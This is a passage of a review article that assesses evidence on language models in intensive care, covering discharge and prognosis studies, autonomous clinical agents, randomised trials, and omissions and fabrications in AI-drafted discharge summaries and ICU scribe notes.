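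The team also analysed borderline patients, who needed no ventilator or vasopressor but were not obviously well. ChatGPT's agreement with the doctors fell to 77.6% in this group. Judging from the published percentages, the doctors discharged about 82% of these patients, so always answering "discharge" would have matched their decisions more often than ChatGPT did. ChatGPT would also have discharged 43.5% of the patients in this group whom the doctors kept.

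Agreement with the doctors also doesn't prove that a decision was right, because they may have kept some patients who were ready to leave. No discharged patient returned to the unit within 24 hours, which supports the doctors' decisions to discharge.

### Predicting a complication alongside two specialists

A patient's later outcome can show whether a model or a clinician predicted correctly. Ay, Tüfek Öztan and colleagues (2026) chose delayed cerebral ischaemia as the outcome in *Phase-Based Dynamic Prediction of Delayed Cerebral Ischemia After Aneurysmal Subarachnoid Hemorrhage*. In this complication, parts of the brain lose their blood supply, typically 3 to 14 days after an aneurysm bursts and bleeds around the brain.

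The team used the records of 216 patients from one Turkish ICU. In May 2026, GPT-5.5 Thinking estimated each patient's risk from day 1 data, then from days 1 and 3, then from days 1, 3 and 5. Two specialists with 14 and 16 years of ICU experience did the same. A separate panel, which didn't know the predictions, could classify 201 of the patients and found that 60 of them had developed the complication. The model's AUROC was 0.703, 0.709 and 0.747 at the three stages, and the specialists' ranged from 0.712 to 0.764.

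Ay and colleagues had decided in advance to test for non-inferiority, allowing the model to be worse than the specialists by no more than a margin of 0.10. To pass, the 95% confidence interval for the difference had to stay above −0.10. The model passed against both specialists at every stage, but the margin was generous. The first specialist scored 0.724 on day 1, which was 0.224 better than chance, and the margin would allow a model to lose almost half of that advantage.

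The result also depended on how finely each side reported risk. The model gave a percentage from 0 to 100, whereas the specialists chose one of four bands, such as 26–50%. The AUROC counts a tie as half a correct ranking. If the model estimates a 44% risk for a patient who developed the complication and 31% for one who did not, it earns full credit for ranking them correctly. A specialist who makes the same estimates has to put both patients in the 26–50% band and earns half credit.

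When the team sorted the model's percentages into the specialists' four bands, the model's AUROC on day 1 fell to 0.666. This was 0.058 below the first specialist's, with a confidence interval for the difference from −0.109 to −0.012. The model no longer met the margin against either specialist on day 1, and the first specialist had apparently done better than the model, since the whole interval is below zero. The model still met the margin with data from days 3 and 5. Sorting into bands discards detail that the model had supplied, so it would have been fairer to ask the specialists for percentages too.

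The model's predictions appeared to improve from day 1 to day 5 because staff had documented the complication in 16 patients by day 5, so the later data partly described it instead of predicting it. Among the 185 patients without documented signs by then, the model's AUROC was 0.706 with day 1 data and 0.710 with data from all three days. Either the later days added little information or the model failed to use it. A score for brain swelling on the first scan, which needs no language model, had an AUROC of 0.716 in the main group.

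The model missed fewer of the affected patients, labelling between 3.3% and 11.7% of them low-risk, depending on the stage, compared with 11.7% to 23.3% for the specialists. But it also labelled fewer of the patients who never developed the complication as low-risk, 30.5% compared with about 53% for the specialists. Using its labels would mean more scans and closer monitoring for people who didn't need them. That may be justified to catch a dangerous complication, but the lower miss rate doesn't reflect better judgement.

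### The strongest results for the models

The most favourable comparisons come from emergency medicine. In *Superhuman performance of a large language model on the reasoning tasks* (2024, published in *Science* in 2026), Brodeur, Buckley and colleagues tested OpenAI's o1 on written cases and then on 76 randomly selected emergency patients in Boston. The model and board-certified physicians each gave second opinions on the diagnosis at triage, after a physician's first evaluation, and on admission to the hospital or the ICU. In a blinded comparison, the model did better than the physicians at all three points.

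Random selection kept the team from choosing patients who suited the model, and blinding kept the reviewers' expectations from favoring either the model or the physicians. But with 76 patients, a single accuracy figure is uncertain by about 11 percentage points in either direction. The physicians also had to work from written notes alone, which puts doctors, who normally see and examine the patient, at a greater disadvantage than a model that can only read.

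*Towards autonomous medical artificial intelligence agents* (Ferber, Hilgers and colleagues, 2026) describes MIRA, an agent that places orders rather than only offering a second opinion. MIRA works in a simulated hospital record system on more than 500 emergency cases from MIMIC-IV. It questions a simulated patient, whose answers come from the history in the clinical notes. It has 11 tools with more than 85,000 options for ordering tests, prescribing drugs, scheduling procedures and arranging admissions. Ferber and colleagues compared it with four board-certified physicians and with a mixed group of four residents and two board-certified physicians, and report that MIRA performed at or above the level of both groups.

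MIRA acts without approval, so its use is autonomous in form. But its patients, like those in RealICU, are stored records, so MIRA never has to recognise and repair the damage from a wrong order.

*Auditable Clinical Support with Decision Agents* (Bao, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes Decision2Care, a competing system that makes decisions without writing text. At each step, its model assigns a probability to every option on a menu, such as the tests it could order next, and fixed rules turn the probabilities into actions. This makes it a borderline language model, but its accuracy was similar when the team took the probabilities from a general language model, Qwen3.8-Flash-Next.

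Decision2Care matched the recorded diagnosis in 86.5% of 546 emergency admissions with 12 diseases. A later version of MIRA reached 86.1% with GPT-OSS-120B, 89.9% with GLM-5 and 91.7% with Claude Sonnet 5. Bao and colleagues also cite the four board-certified physicians from the MIRA study, who correctly diagnosed 77.6% of a random sample of 290 cases. Adjusted to the same mix of diseases, Decision2Care's accuracy was 84.6%.

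These averages are a weak guide to performance in the ICU. Appendicitis and gallbladder inflammation made up 277 of the 546 admissions, and few such patients need intensive care. Twenty-one patients had pneumonia, the disease that brought the 58-year-old man to the ICU. Decision2Care was right in 45.7% of the attempts on these cases, and the best version of MIRA in 53.3%. Some of the misses may be due to labelling, because the answer key was the hospital's recorded main diagnosis, and a patient with both pneumonia and sepsis could reasonably be recorded under either.

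The drug orders were more impressive. Decision2Care followed guidelines in 88.2% of its decisions on drug categories, compared with 81.4% for the care the hospital documented on the first day. The rules around the model contributed to its safety. For a patient with appendicitis and an allergy to the antibiotic cefaclor, an allergy check flagged the model's first choice, ceftriaxone, and its second, cefazolin, before a third combination passed. A similar check could protect the man whose penicillin allergy appears only in a 2019 letter, but only if someone had entered the allergy where the software looks for it.

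However, this comparison covered only patients whom the competing systems had diagnosed correctly. Adherence is also an imperfect measure of care, because a doctor who rightly withholds fluid from a patient with a failing heart may score lower.

Only the part of the study on predicting death involved ICU clinicians. Three clinicians received every available record for 72 patients and estimated each patient's risk of death within 30 and 90 days. Decision2Care read about half of the records and ranked the patients about as well, taking 2.2 seconds compared with 3.4 minutes for the clinicians. The team had deliberately oversampled cases that the agent got wrong. After correcting for this, Decision2Care's AUROC for death within 30 days was 0.90, and the clinicians' values ranged from 0.88 to 0.93.

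In ICU patients with a brain haemorrhage or head injury, Decision2Care also predicted death in hospital better from 12 hours of records than three standard severity scores did from 24 hours. In six other groups, including patients with sepsis, there was no clear difference.

That is good evidence about prognosis, but predicting death is different from deciding on treatment. The prediction can even depend on a treatment decision. If doctors have already chosen to limit a patient's care, the patient is more likely to die, and the record may reflect that choice. A model that detects the choice in the record will then look accurate, even if its prediction doesn't reflect how ill the patient is.

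The o1, MIRA and Decision2Care diagnoses all concern patients of Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston, as does RealICU, so the four studies are less independent than they appear. Only Decision2Care's mortality predictions were tested at another hospital, Stanford, where they reached an AUROC of 0.81 in 555 patients with a blood clot in the lung and 0.77 in 78 with pneumonia, similar to the results in Boston.

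### Which patients the comparisons leave out

*Reasoning in Real World Clinical Care* (Sivanathan, Nageswaran and colleagues, 2026) argues that such results overstate the models' ability because the studies leave out the hardest patients. Its criticism covers triage software that would decide, with little or no clinician involvement, how urgently a new patient needs help. It excludes tools for clinicians. Eight of the 13 authors list a company, Atman Labs, as an affiliation, and the paper declares no conflict of interest. It contains no new experiment and relies on published studies, which readers can check.

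Part of the argument concerns who wrote the patient's history. Even at triage, o1 read notes that clinicians had already organized, and MIRA's simulated patient drew on discharge summaries. As an example of how much this can matter, Sivanathan and colleagues cite *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, 2026). Given prepared descriptions, GPT-4o, Llama 3 and Command R+ identified the relevant condition in 94.9% of scenarios. When members of the public described the problem in a chat, the figure fell below 34.5%.

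The objection is somewhat weaker in an ICU, because a sedated patient on a ventilator can't give his own history, and a system there would really work from clinicians' notes and monitor readings. But notes also contain clinicians' reasoning. When an emergency doctor writes that she has ordered a chest scan to look for a clot, she has already done much of the diagnostic work, and a model that reads her note gets credit for her suspicion. Such a model might summarise the case well once the note is written but be of little use before then.

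Missing information is a problem in both settings. In *Medical errors in large language models revealed using 1,000 synthetic clinical transcripts*, Auger and Scott (2026) simulated patients with headaches and varied how much of the history the models received. According to Sivanathan and colleagues, the models flagged a decision as not yet possible in 5.2% of cases when given the full history, and in only 13.8% when given a fifth of it.

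Studies also tend to exclude uncertain cases. Ferber and colleagues excluded encounters with incomplete documentation. Among the ICU studies, Zheng and colleagues excluded patients whose diagnosis specialists still disputed after discussing it as a team. Ay and colleagues excluded 13 patients who died or were brain-dead before day 5, because their design required data from that day. The excluded patients with baseline data had more severe bleeds than the included patients, with a median grade of 4.5 compared with 2.0 on a five-grade scale.

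Excluding patients with unclear diagnoses makes practical sense, because a test needs a correct answer and nobody has one for a disputed case. But a doctor on a night shift can't exclude these patients, and they are often the ones she most wants help with.

Another filter is the model's own confidence. *From Concept to Clinic* (Saenz, Schumacher and colleagues, 2026) studied an autonomous system for primary care by telemedicine. Sivanathan and colleagues report that the system's leading diagnosis matched the clinician's in 96.3% of encounters where its confidence passed a threshold set in advance, and in 87.0% of encounters below that threshold. Disagreement was therefore about three and a half times as common below the threshold (13.0% against 3.7%).

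Decision2Care shows the same pattern more strongly. At its threshold, it retained 269 of the 546 admissions and diagnosed 265 of them correctly, or 98.5%. Of the 277 it passed on for review, it had diagnosed 210 correctly, or 76%. The filter is a sensible safety measure if a doctor actually takes over those 277 patients, and the 98.5% figure is misleading only if someone quotes it as the accuracy for all patients.

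Nearly half of the retained cases (130 of 269) were appendicitis, and Decision2Care got all of them right. Few ICU patients have such a clear problem, so the same threshold might retain very few cases there.

Any such filter needs a measure of confidence that is lower when the model is wrong. GPT-5.5 Thinking's self-rated confidence averaged about 74 out of 100 when its predictions about delayed cerebral ischaemia were right and about 73 when they were wrong. Around a quarter of its high-confidence predictions were wrong. Decision2Care's software reads a probability directly from the model, and this measure worked much better, separating correct diagnoses from incorrect ones with an AUROC of 0.831. The tasks were too different to prove that the method of measurement made the difference, but a model's self-rated confidence needs testing before a hospital relies on it.

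Bao and colleagues also tested the effect of misleading evidence by replacing the decisive test results with normal findings. Overall accuracy fell to 22.2%. The agent then retained only 4.2% of the cases, which is the right reaction, but about one in six of the diagnoses it retained was wrong.

### Randomised trials

Researchers have rarely run the randomised trials needed to learn whether patients do better with a model than without one. Sivanathan and colleagues cite two reviews. *Testing and Evaluation of Health Care Applications of Large Language Models* (Bedi, Liu and colleagues, 2025) found that only 5% of 519 evaluations used data from real patient care. *LLM-assisted systematic review of large language models in clinical medicine* (Chen, Alyakin and colleagues, 2026) covered 4,609 studies published up to late 2025, of which 19, or about one in 240, were prospective randomised trials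 with real-world data.

Prospective studies are also scarce in intensive care. *Artificial intelligence and computerized decision support in adult intensive care* (Munoz, Fernandez-Araujo and Ruiz-Cacho, 2026) describes the clinical impact of such systems as uncertain because most studies develop models rather than evaluate them prospectively.

Two completed trials and one planned trial show how much trial designs can vary. *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026) tested a tool in Kenyan clinics. *A large language model for complex cardiology care* (O'Sullivan, Palepu and colleagues, 2026) tested Google's AMIE system with heart specialists. The planned trial is the MetroWest Artificial Intelligence Research Workgroup's *Prospective Evaluation of a Point-of-Care Artificial Intelligence Model in Critical Care Outcomes* (NCT07293078).

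| Trial | Comparator | Endpoint | Who decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agweyu and colleagues | The same record system without the tool | Treatment failure within 14 days | The clinician |
| O’Sullivan and colleagues | Cardiologists without AMIE | Ratings of written assessments by blinded subspecialists | The cardiologist, on past cases |
| MetroWest Artificial Intelligence Research Workgroup | Standard ICU care | A composite of medical errors | The treating team |

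#### Primary care in Kenya

The Kenyan tool, AI Consult, is a language model inside the electronic record system of Penda Health, a chain of clinics. An earlier evaluation there, *AI-based Clinical Decision Support* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025), found that clinicians with access to the tool made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors. In a survey, all of them said it improved the care they gave.

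Agweyu and colleagues then tested whether patients recovered more often when their clinician had the tool. They randomised 103 clinical officers, who treat patients in Kenya without being physicians, across 16 clinics. Fifty-two had the tool and 51 did not. The trial was cluster-randomised, meaning that all of an officer's patients were in the same group. If patients had been randomised individually, an officer could have learned something from the tool with one patient and applied it to another in the comparison group.

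Between April and July 2025, the officers saw 9,691 patients. Experts judged which patients had suffered a treatment failure. The medical education site ReachMD reports rates of 2.2% with the tool and 2.0% without it, a difference that was not statistically significant. The tool did improve treatment plans and documentation. University of Birmingham's *AI clinical support tool improved clinician decisions in real-world primary care trial* (2026) describes the tool as safe, although the lack of a significant difference doesn't prove that the two groups fared equally well.

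The decisions that experts rated more highly therefore did not measurably improve patients' outcomes within two weeks. Most patients in both groups recovered, which left little room for improvement, and epocrates, a reference service for clinicians, estimates that detecting a modest gain would require more than 100,000 patients. The experts may also have given higher ratings for things that matter little to recovery, such as fuller notes. The ICU studies above all measured answers or predictions rather than their effects on patients, so better results in those studies might not lead to better outcomes either.

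The clinicians kept full responsibility, so the trial tested the tool's advice. It can't show what would have happened if the tool had prescribed by itself, particularly since clinicians in Kenya also adopted some harmful advice from such a system.

#### Cardiologists with and without AMIE

O'Sullivan and colleagues had two general cardiologists assess the records of each of 107 patients with suspected inherited heart disease. One cardiologist could read an assessment by AMIE, a system running on Gemini 2.0 Flash, and ask it questions in a chat. The other worked alone. Nine cardiologists took part, and access to AMIE was randomly assigned for each case. Three subspecialists then compared the two assessments without knowing which cardiologist had access to AMIE.

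They preferred the assisted assessment in 46.7% of cases and the unassisted one in 32.7%, and saw no difference in the rest. Clinically significant errors occurred in 14 of the assisted assessments (13.1%) and 26 of the unassisted ones (24.3%). Important content was missing from 17.8% of the assisted assessments and 37.4% of the unassisted ones.

This is the best evidence here for a model that supports an expert's own writing, because AMIE filled in the same form that the cardiologist had to complete, and the cardiologist produced the final version. But the cardiologists reported a fabrication that was likely to matter clinically in 6.5% of cases. In one, AMIE described an abnormality of the heart muscle that was not in the imaging report, and withdrew it when the cardiologist asked about it. AMIE also had no dates for the scans, so it concluded that one of two measurements of heart function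 must be wrong, when the patient had received treatment between them.

The trial was randomised, but no patient's care depended on it. The cardiologists assessed past cases and could take their time, whereas an ICU doctor makes a decision every minute or two. They reported saving time in about half of the cases, based on their own estimates. The trial had no AMIE-only group, so we can't tell from it how many of the model's errors the cardiologists removed.

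#### Trials in intensive care

NCT07293078 would come closest to addressing how an ICU should use a model. The trial would randomise 1,000 adults in medical ICUs at community hospitals to standard care or to care with additional advice from a language model. MetroWest Artificial Intelligence Research Workgroup lists the model as ChatGPT-5. Staff would first evaluate and treat all patients as usual. For patients in the second group, someone would then submit de-identified admission notes, laboratory results and imaging reports to the model.

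The trial's listed start date was 1 January 2026, but a copy of its registry entry from 19 May 2026, under the title *Point-of-Care AI Assistance and Critical Care Outcomes*, still gave the status as "not yet recruiting". ChatGPT-5 will be several generations old by the time results appear.

The main endpoint is a composite of medical errors, which is closer to the measure that improved in Kenya than to the one that didn't. A drop in errors would be useful, but it wouldn't establish that more patients survive. The trial is also unmasked, and if the people counting errors know which patients had the model's advice, their expectations could influence the count.

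A smaller trial in Korea has already finished. In Seoul National University Hospital's *Generative AI-Assisted Clinical Decision Support for Medical Intensive Care Unit Physicians*, physicians worked some periods with a generative AI system and others without it, in random order. The pilot tested whether such support is feasible and useful, but no results appear to have been published as of early October 2026. In both ICU trials the model only advises, so neither can show how patients would fare if the model changed the norepinephrine rate itself.

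## How clinical drafts are produced and where errors enter

Some hospitals use language models in routine care to draft discharge summaries, which tell the next doctor what happened during a stay and what still has to be done. Suppose the man with septic shock recovers and leaves the ICU after nine days. His summary has to cover the shock, the time on the ventilator, the end date of his antibiotic, the penicillin allergy from the 2019 letter and the blood pressure tablets that someone must restart. This information passes through several steps before a doctor signs the summary, and different errors can enter at each.

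Drafts can contain omissions, inaccuracies and fabrications. An omission leaves out something relevant that is in the record. *Evaluating large language models for drafting emergency department encounter summaries* (Williams, Bains and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes the other two by checking the notes. An inaccuracy contradicts a correct value in the notes, for example by putting the start of ventilation on the wrong night. A fabrication has no correct counterpart there, as when a draft mentions a cardiology appointment that nobody discussed.

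### Choosing what the model reads

Software first selects the parts of the record that go into the prompt. *Assessing the quality of AI-generated and physician-written discharge summaries* (Mehri, Nadalini and colleagues, 2026) describes a tool used at a Dutch academic hospital and made by Epic, an electronic record system company. The tool gave GPT-4o the problem list, coded events and certain types of notes. Laboratory results, vital signs and scans reached the model only if someone had mentioned them in a note.

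If the software selects only notes from the current admission, and a patient's penicillin allergy is recorded only in older notes, the draft will omit it. A clinician who compares the draft with the selected notes won't catch the omission, because the allergy is missing from both.

Even a complete set of notes lacks much of what doctors put in a discharge summary. *Discharge Summary Generation Is Not Just Summarization* (Dua, Wolff and colleagues, 2026) examined 200 hospital admissions from MIMIC-III, an older database of intensive care patients. A language model split the physicians' summaries into 33,522 facts and found 18.8% of them in the earlier notes. The others may be decisions made on the day of discharge, things the patient said, or conclusions the doctor drew from the whole stay.

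The 18.8% figure probably underestimates what the record contained. The search covered notes but not separate tables of laboratory results, and a passage had to support a fact in full, so a conclusion drawn from several days of notes could count as unsupported. But even if the true share were twice as high, a perfect summary of the notes would still leave most of the document for a doctor to write.

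### Turning speech into notes

Ambient scribes record a conversation, transcribe it with speech recognition software, and use a language model to turn the transcript into a note. This is hard to do on ICU rounds because doctors, nurses, pharmacists and respiratory therapists may all speak, sometimes with another team talking nearby. If the software transcribes "norepinephrine" as "epinephrine", the model may write a fluent note about the wrong drug.

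*Feasibility of Tailoring Artificial Intelligence–Assisted Ambient Scribes for Intensive Care Unit Rounds* (Verma, Bains and colleagues, 2026) tested the last of these steps on five simulated rounds based on real cases. People had checked the transcripts beforehand, so the study can't show how often a scribe would mishear a drug. A few transcript errors remained, and in some instances the model corrected them without marking the change, apparently by inferring the right information from context. This is useful when the inference is right, but the same behaviour could replace a deliberately unusual dose with the usual one.

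Three doctors, who knew which model had written each note, checked about 100 items per case. Claude 3.5 Sonnet recorded 69% of them correctly, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet recorded 80%. The newer model omitted fewer items (9.3% compared with 21.6%) but invented more (3.9% compared with 1.3%). Its notes were twice as long, at about 1,094 words, which may explain part of both differences.

More than half of each model's errors concerned the plan, the part of the note with instructions for the next shift. Claude 3.5 Sonnet left out an instruction to stop giving fluids to a patient who had accumulated too much. Both models left out a nurse's concern about isolating a patient for influenza. Claude 3.7 Sonnet wrote that no transfusion was needed, although nobody on the round had discussed one.

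The transfusion sentence may be a side effect of trying to prevent omissions. Verma and colleagues gave the models a template with headings for most organ systems, and the models sometimes made up content for a heading that the team had not discussed.

A scribe's draft also omits whatever the team doesn't say. Verma and colleagues cite a study of ICU trainees whose written notes before rounds lacked 22.9% of the relevant data and whose spoken presentations lacked 42.4%. The trainees had to find the data themselves, while the models only had to record what people said, so these figures don't show that the models did better.

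### Putting nine days in order

The simplest method is to give the model all the notes at once and ask for a summary. *MedFactEval and MedAgentBrief* (Grolleau, Alsentzer and colleagues, 2025) describes a more gradual method developed at Stanford. MedAgentBrief writes a first draft from the admission note and the latest progress note. It then goes through the other progress notes in date order, adds important information from each, and tags every new statement with the note it came from. Finally, it checks the draft for unsupported claims and turns the tags into citations.

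For each of 30 patients, senior physicians chose three facts that a good summary must include, such as a new diagnosis or a change of treatment. With GPT-4o, a single prompt captured 48% of these facts and MedAgentBrief captured 65%. Some of the missing facts may never have been available to the model, because the physicians picked them from the final discharge summaries. Dua and colleagues found that such summaries contain much that earlier notes do not.

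Drafts commonly contain errors about when, or whether, something happened. ICU notes contain many plans that doctors later cancel, and doctors often copy yesterday's note forward and edit it, so an outdated plan can stay in the notes for days. On his first night, the man's team might have written that they would add vasopressin if his blood pressure fell further. A draft that reports this plan as something they did would be wrong about his treatment, even though its words came from a real note.

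Several studies have found errors of this kind. Williams and colleagues describe a GPT-4 summary that gave the interim plan, to wait for blood tests and a psychiatric opinion, as the final one, although the doctors had since decided the patient could go home. *Large Language Model Summarization of Physician-to-Physician Calls for Interhospital Transfer of Patients* reports that a model listed drugs as given when the referring doctor had only considered them or had them ready. In *Automated Brief Hospital Course Summarization in Cardiac Surgery*, 15 surgeons made 150 ratings of drafts based on stored records. They gave one of the two lowest scores for correctness 35 times, and in 26 of those cases they thought the draft had the wrong date relative to the operation.

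Repeated summarising can make the problem worse. *Evaluating Hospital Course Summarization by an Electronic Health Record–Based Large Language Model* (Small, Austrian and colleagues, 2025) tested an earlier version of Epic's tool that used GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. The models could not process all the notes from a stay at once, so the tool summarised each note, combined the results into daily summaries, and then summarised the differences between days. This often put events in the wrong order. Newer models accept much longer prompts, so they do not need this workaround for a week's stay, but they may need it for a month in intensive care.

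A model can also supply a reason that nobody gave. *Comparing artificial intelligence- vs clinician-authored summaries* describes an AI summary that attributed a higher dose of a diabetes drug to worsening control of the disease, when the doctor had raised the dose because the patient tolerated the starting dose well. Such a fabrication is hard to spot because the change of dose is real.

### Checks and source links

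A second pass by a model, like the last step of MedAgentBrief, is good at catching additions and alterations but poor at catching omissions. Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*, built 500 pairs of clinical notes that differed by a single error and asked language models to score both notes in each pair. Chance would give the flawed note the lower score 50% of the time. The eight checkers they compared did so in 79% to 94% of cases when the error was an addition or alteration, but in only 50% to 63% when it was an omission.

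Omissions are harder to detect than fabrications because the note contains no sentence to compare with the source. Fox and colleagues therefore had the model first list the facts established in the consultation and then look for each one in the note. One version of this method detected 24.6% of the notes with omissions and wrongly flagged 2.7% of the complete ones. Another detected 36.9% and wrongly flagged 6.2%. These figures come from a company, Composo, testing its own methods, and even the second version missed more than 60% of the notes with omissions.

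Source links have the same limitation. A doctor who doubts a sentence about the man's antibiotic can open the note it came from, but an allergy that the draft leaves out has no link. A link also confirms only that the statement appears in a note. If a doctor copied an outdated plan into that note, the citation will be accurate even though the plan is wrong. In the *Anonymized sample of a MedAgentBrief-generated summary*, the citations are behind a "Show Citations" control, so a hurried reader may never look at them.

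### Editing and signing

The doctor's edits are the last chance to correct a draft before it enters the record. Small and colleagues simulated a busy ward by giving ten residents ten minutes to read each patient's record and three minutes to improve a summary, without telling them whether a doctor or the model had written it. The residents changed 31.5% of the model's text and 44.8% of the doctors' text.

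Senior physicians then compared the edited versions and found those that started from the model's draft more complete. But in 26% of 200 comparisons, they judged that the version that started from a doctor's text had fewer fabrications and errors, compared with only 9.5% for the version that started from the model's draft. Most of these differences were slight. The residents had evidently left some of the model's errors uncorrected.

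### MedAgentBrief on a hospital ward

The early tests used stored records and models that are now long outdated. Williams and colleagues had GPT-4 write 100 emergency summaries, of which 47 omitted something relevant and 42 contained a fabrication. Of the 48 fabrications they classified, 15 were guesses at words removed for privacy. *Physician- and Large Language Model-Generated Hospital Discharge Summaries* (2025), also from the University of California, San Francisco, found an average of 2.91 errors per summary for the model and 1.82 for physicians. Reviewers who didn't know the source rated the two about equally good overall.

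Stanford then tried MedAgentBrief on current patients in one general medical unit from 1 August to 11 October 2025. The system used Gemini 2.5 Pro to write a new draft for each patient every night. It emailed the drafts to the 11 attending physicians, who could use or ignore them. It produced 1,274 drafts for 384 discharges, and the physicians used AI content in 219 of the final summaries (57%). The results appeared in *JAMA Network Open* on 8 May 2026 (Stanford University, 2026).

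The physicians gave safety feedback on 100 unedited drafts. They reported omissions in 25, inaccuracies in 20 and fabrications in 2. They saw no potential for harm in 88. Of the other 12, they rated 9 as unlikely to cause mild harm, 2 as likely or extremely likely to cause mild harm, and 1 as likely to cause moderate harm. TechTarget's *Agentic AI discharge summaries linked to safety, clinician wellbeing* reports that two independent investigators immediately reviewed the moderate-harm case and decided it posed no risk.

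These results are encouraging, but the 100 drafts were not a random sample. Physicians commented on 88 of the 219 drafts they used and only 12 of the 165 they didn't, so drafts they rejected for being poor may be largely missing from the results. Physicians could also report only the omissions they noticed. None of the 100 drafts was rated as likely to cause severe harm, but even a random sample of this size can't rule out a true rate of up to about 3%.

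The measured time saving was small. Among seven physicians with earlier data, five spent less time on each summary and two spent up to 1.5 minutes more. Overall, time per summary fell from 10.7 minutes to 7.8, a difference that could be due to chance. TechTarget reports that more than 65% of the physicians thought they had saved time, and that nearly a third put the saving at over 15 minutes per summary, which is more than the 10.7 minutes logged for the task before the pilot. The logs counted only time spent in the discharge summary, so they may have missed some time saved on reading notes, but a gap this large suggests that the physicians overestimated the benefit.

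Average burnout fell from 1.75 to 1.20 on a scale from 0 to 4, a difference unlikely to be due to chance alone. The result comes from ten physicians, two of whom had higher scores afterwards. There was no comparison group, so something else, such as a lighter autumn workload, could have caused the drop. Perceived mental workload did not change significantly.

### Drafts without a doctor's edits

Mehri and colleagues compared unedited model drafts with physician-written summaries, which the pilot lacked, for 292 patients discharged in one week of April 2025. For each patient, two of eight clinicians scored both versions from 1 to 5 for completeness, correctness and conciseness, without knowing which was which.

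The model's and physicians' summaries both had a median total score of 14 out of 15, but the model's scored lower for completeness and higher for conciseness. They averaged 124 words, compared with 204 for the physicians' summaries. A shorter summary is more pleasant to read, but that doesn't make up for the omission if it leaves out a drug.

The reviewers' trust in the model's and the physicians' summaries differed more than the scores they gave them. Both reviewers said they would trust the physician's version for routine use in 95.5% of cases and the model's in 85.3%. They both rejected nine of the model's summaries and none of the physicians'. Twenty of the model's summaries scored 2 or lower for completeness. Ten of these lacked parts of the clinical course, and nine lacked parts of the management plan.

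The reviewers found no fabrications, but they didn't have the full patient records, so this result is better evidence that the summaries read well than that they were true. The reviewers could notice an implausible statement or an obvious gap, but they couldn't have told a sensible invented follow-up appointment from a real one.

There is almost no evidence from drafts that doctors actually used in an ICU. None of the 12 departments with at least two summaries in the study was an ICU. The Stanford pilot took place on a general ward with less severely ill patients, and Small and colleagues chose stays of four to eight days. The two studies closest to intensive care used simulated rounds (Verma and colleagues) and stored records (Dua and colleagues). Drafting could well be harder in an ICU, where stays are longer and treatment is reversed more often.

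### Error rates with different units

Reported omission rates range from 6.8% to 67%, largely because the studies counted different things.

| Study and drafting model | What was counted | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Verma and colleagues, Claude 3.7 Sonnet | About 100 items per simulated round | 9.3% of items missing |
| Grolleau and colleagues, GPT-4o | Three key facts per patient | 35% of facts missing |
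| Dua and colleagues, Llama-3.3-70B | Facts in the physician's summary that were also in the notes | 67% of facts missing |
| Stanford pilot, Gemini 2.5 Pro | Whole drafts | 25% of drafts with a reported omission |
| Mehri and colleagues, GPT-4o | Whole drafts | 6.8% of drafts scored 2 or lower for completeness |

A long draft can be likely to contain an error even when each statement in it is rarely wrong. If a draft has n statements and each is wrong with probability p, independently of the others, the chance of at least one error is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. With 40 statements and an error rate of 2%, the chance is about 55%. Under the same assumptions, a patient's notes from nine days, written once a day, would almost certainly contain at least one error. In practice errors cluster and repeat, which lowers the chance.

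The fabrication rates from the simulated rounds and the Stanford pilot can't be compared directly, because one is a share of items and the other a share of drafts. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's 3.9% on the simulated rounds means about four invented items in every note of about 100 items. The 2% in the Stanford pilot means that physicians reported a fabrication in one draft out of fifty. Verma and colleagues also checked every item against a transcript, while the Stanford physicians reported what they noticed.

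To count omissions, someone must also decide what the summary should have included. Dua and colleagues used physicians' summaries as the standard. These averaged about 168 facts, compared with 52 in Llama's. Llama's summaries therefore had to leave out most of the physicians' facts, some of which may not have mattered. They also included 3,574 facts that were in the notes but not in the physicians' summaries, and some of these may have been useful.

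### How an omission steers the next decision

The next doctor usually has only minutes to read the summary and may never open the notes behind it. If something is missing, such as the man's blood pressure tablets, she may assume the ICU left it out on purpose. Nothing prompts anyone to look for a tablet that isn't on the list, whereas an invented cardiology appointment would be discovered when the clinic had no record of it.

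Leaving out the reason for a decision can be as harmful as leaving out the decision. On one of the simulated ICU rounds, the team stopped morphine because of the patient's age and worsening kidney function, but Claude 3.5 Sonnet recorded only that they had stopped it. A night doctor who finds the patient in pain could restart the drug without knowing why her colleagues had stopped it. Grolleau and colleagues describe a summary that presented a switch between blood thinners, from fondaparinux to apixaban, as the start of treatment. If the first drug had failed, the next doctor would need to know that before choosing a third.

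Leaving out doctors' uncertainty has a similar effect. Suppose the man's doctors thought pneumonia the most likely cause of his breathlessness but had not ruled out a clot in the lung. If the summary mentions only pneumonia, the ward team has less reason to order a scan when he becomes breathless again. Incomplete accounts of diagnostic uncertainty were one of the three main kinds of omission in the Stanford pilot. Doctors make the same mistake in their own notes, where Fox and colleagues found a doctor's "i think you've got a little contusion" recorded as a definite diagnosis.

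According to the Stanford paper, as quoted by TechTarget, physicians could identify the omissions during review, and none of the omissions changed an immediate treatment decision. But these physicians were treating the patients and could fill the gaps from memory, which a family doctor who receives the summary can't do. The pilot didn't track what later readers did with the summaries.

Such gaps are most likely to matter for medication, where drafts are often weak. In *Expert Evaluation and Consensus on GPT-4o Summaries of Clinical Letters* (Deschepper, 2026), 31 clinicians assessed summaries of 30 discharge letters. The medication section had the lowest share of correct answers and the most fabrications, and the clinicians agreed least about it. Fox and colleagues describe a related audit of 565 notes from three commercial scribes, in which 31.3% of the notes contained at least one verified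 failure. The largest group of failures was missing or wrong information about allergies and medication.

Only one of these studies directly addressed the effect on decisions. *A Bilingual On-Premises AI Agent for Clinical Drafting* describes a system that drafts assessments of patients before anaesthesia. Two raters judged how each of 100 drafts would affect decision-making, and 34.5% of the 200 ratings were positive, 49% neutral and 16.5% negative. These ratings are opinions about likely effects. Measuring the actual effect would require giving doctors the same case with and without a single line, such as the reason for stopping morphine, and comparing their orders.

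## What reviewing clinicians catch and miss

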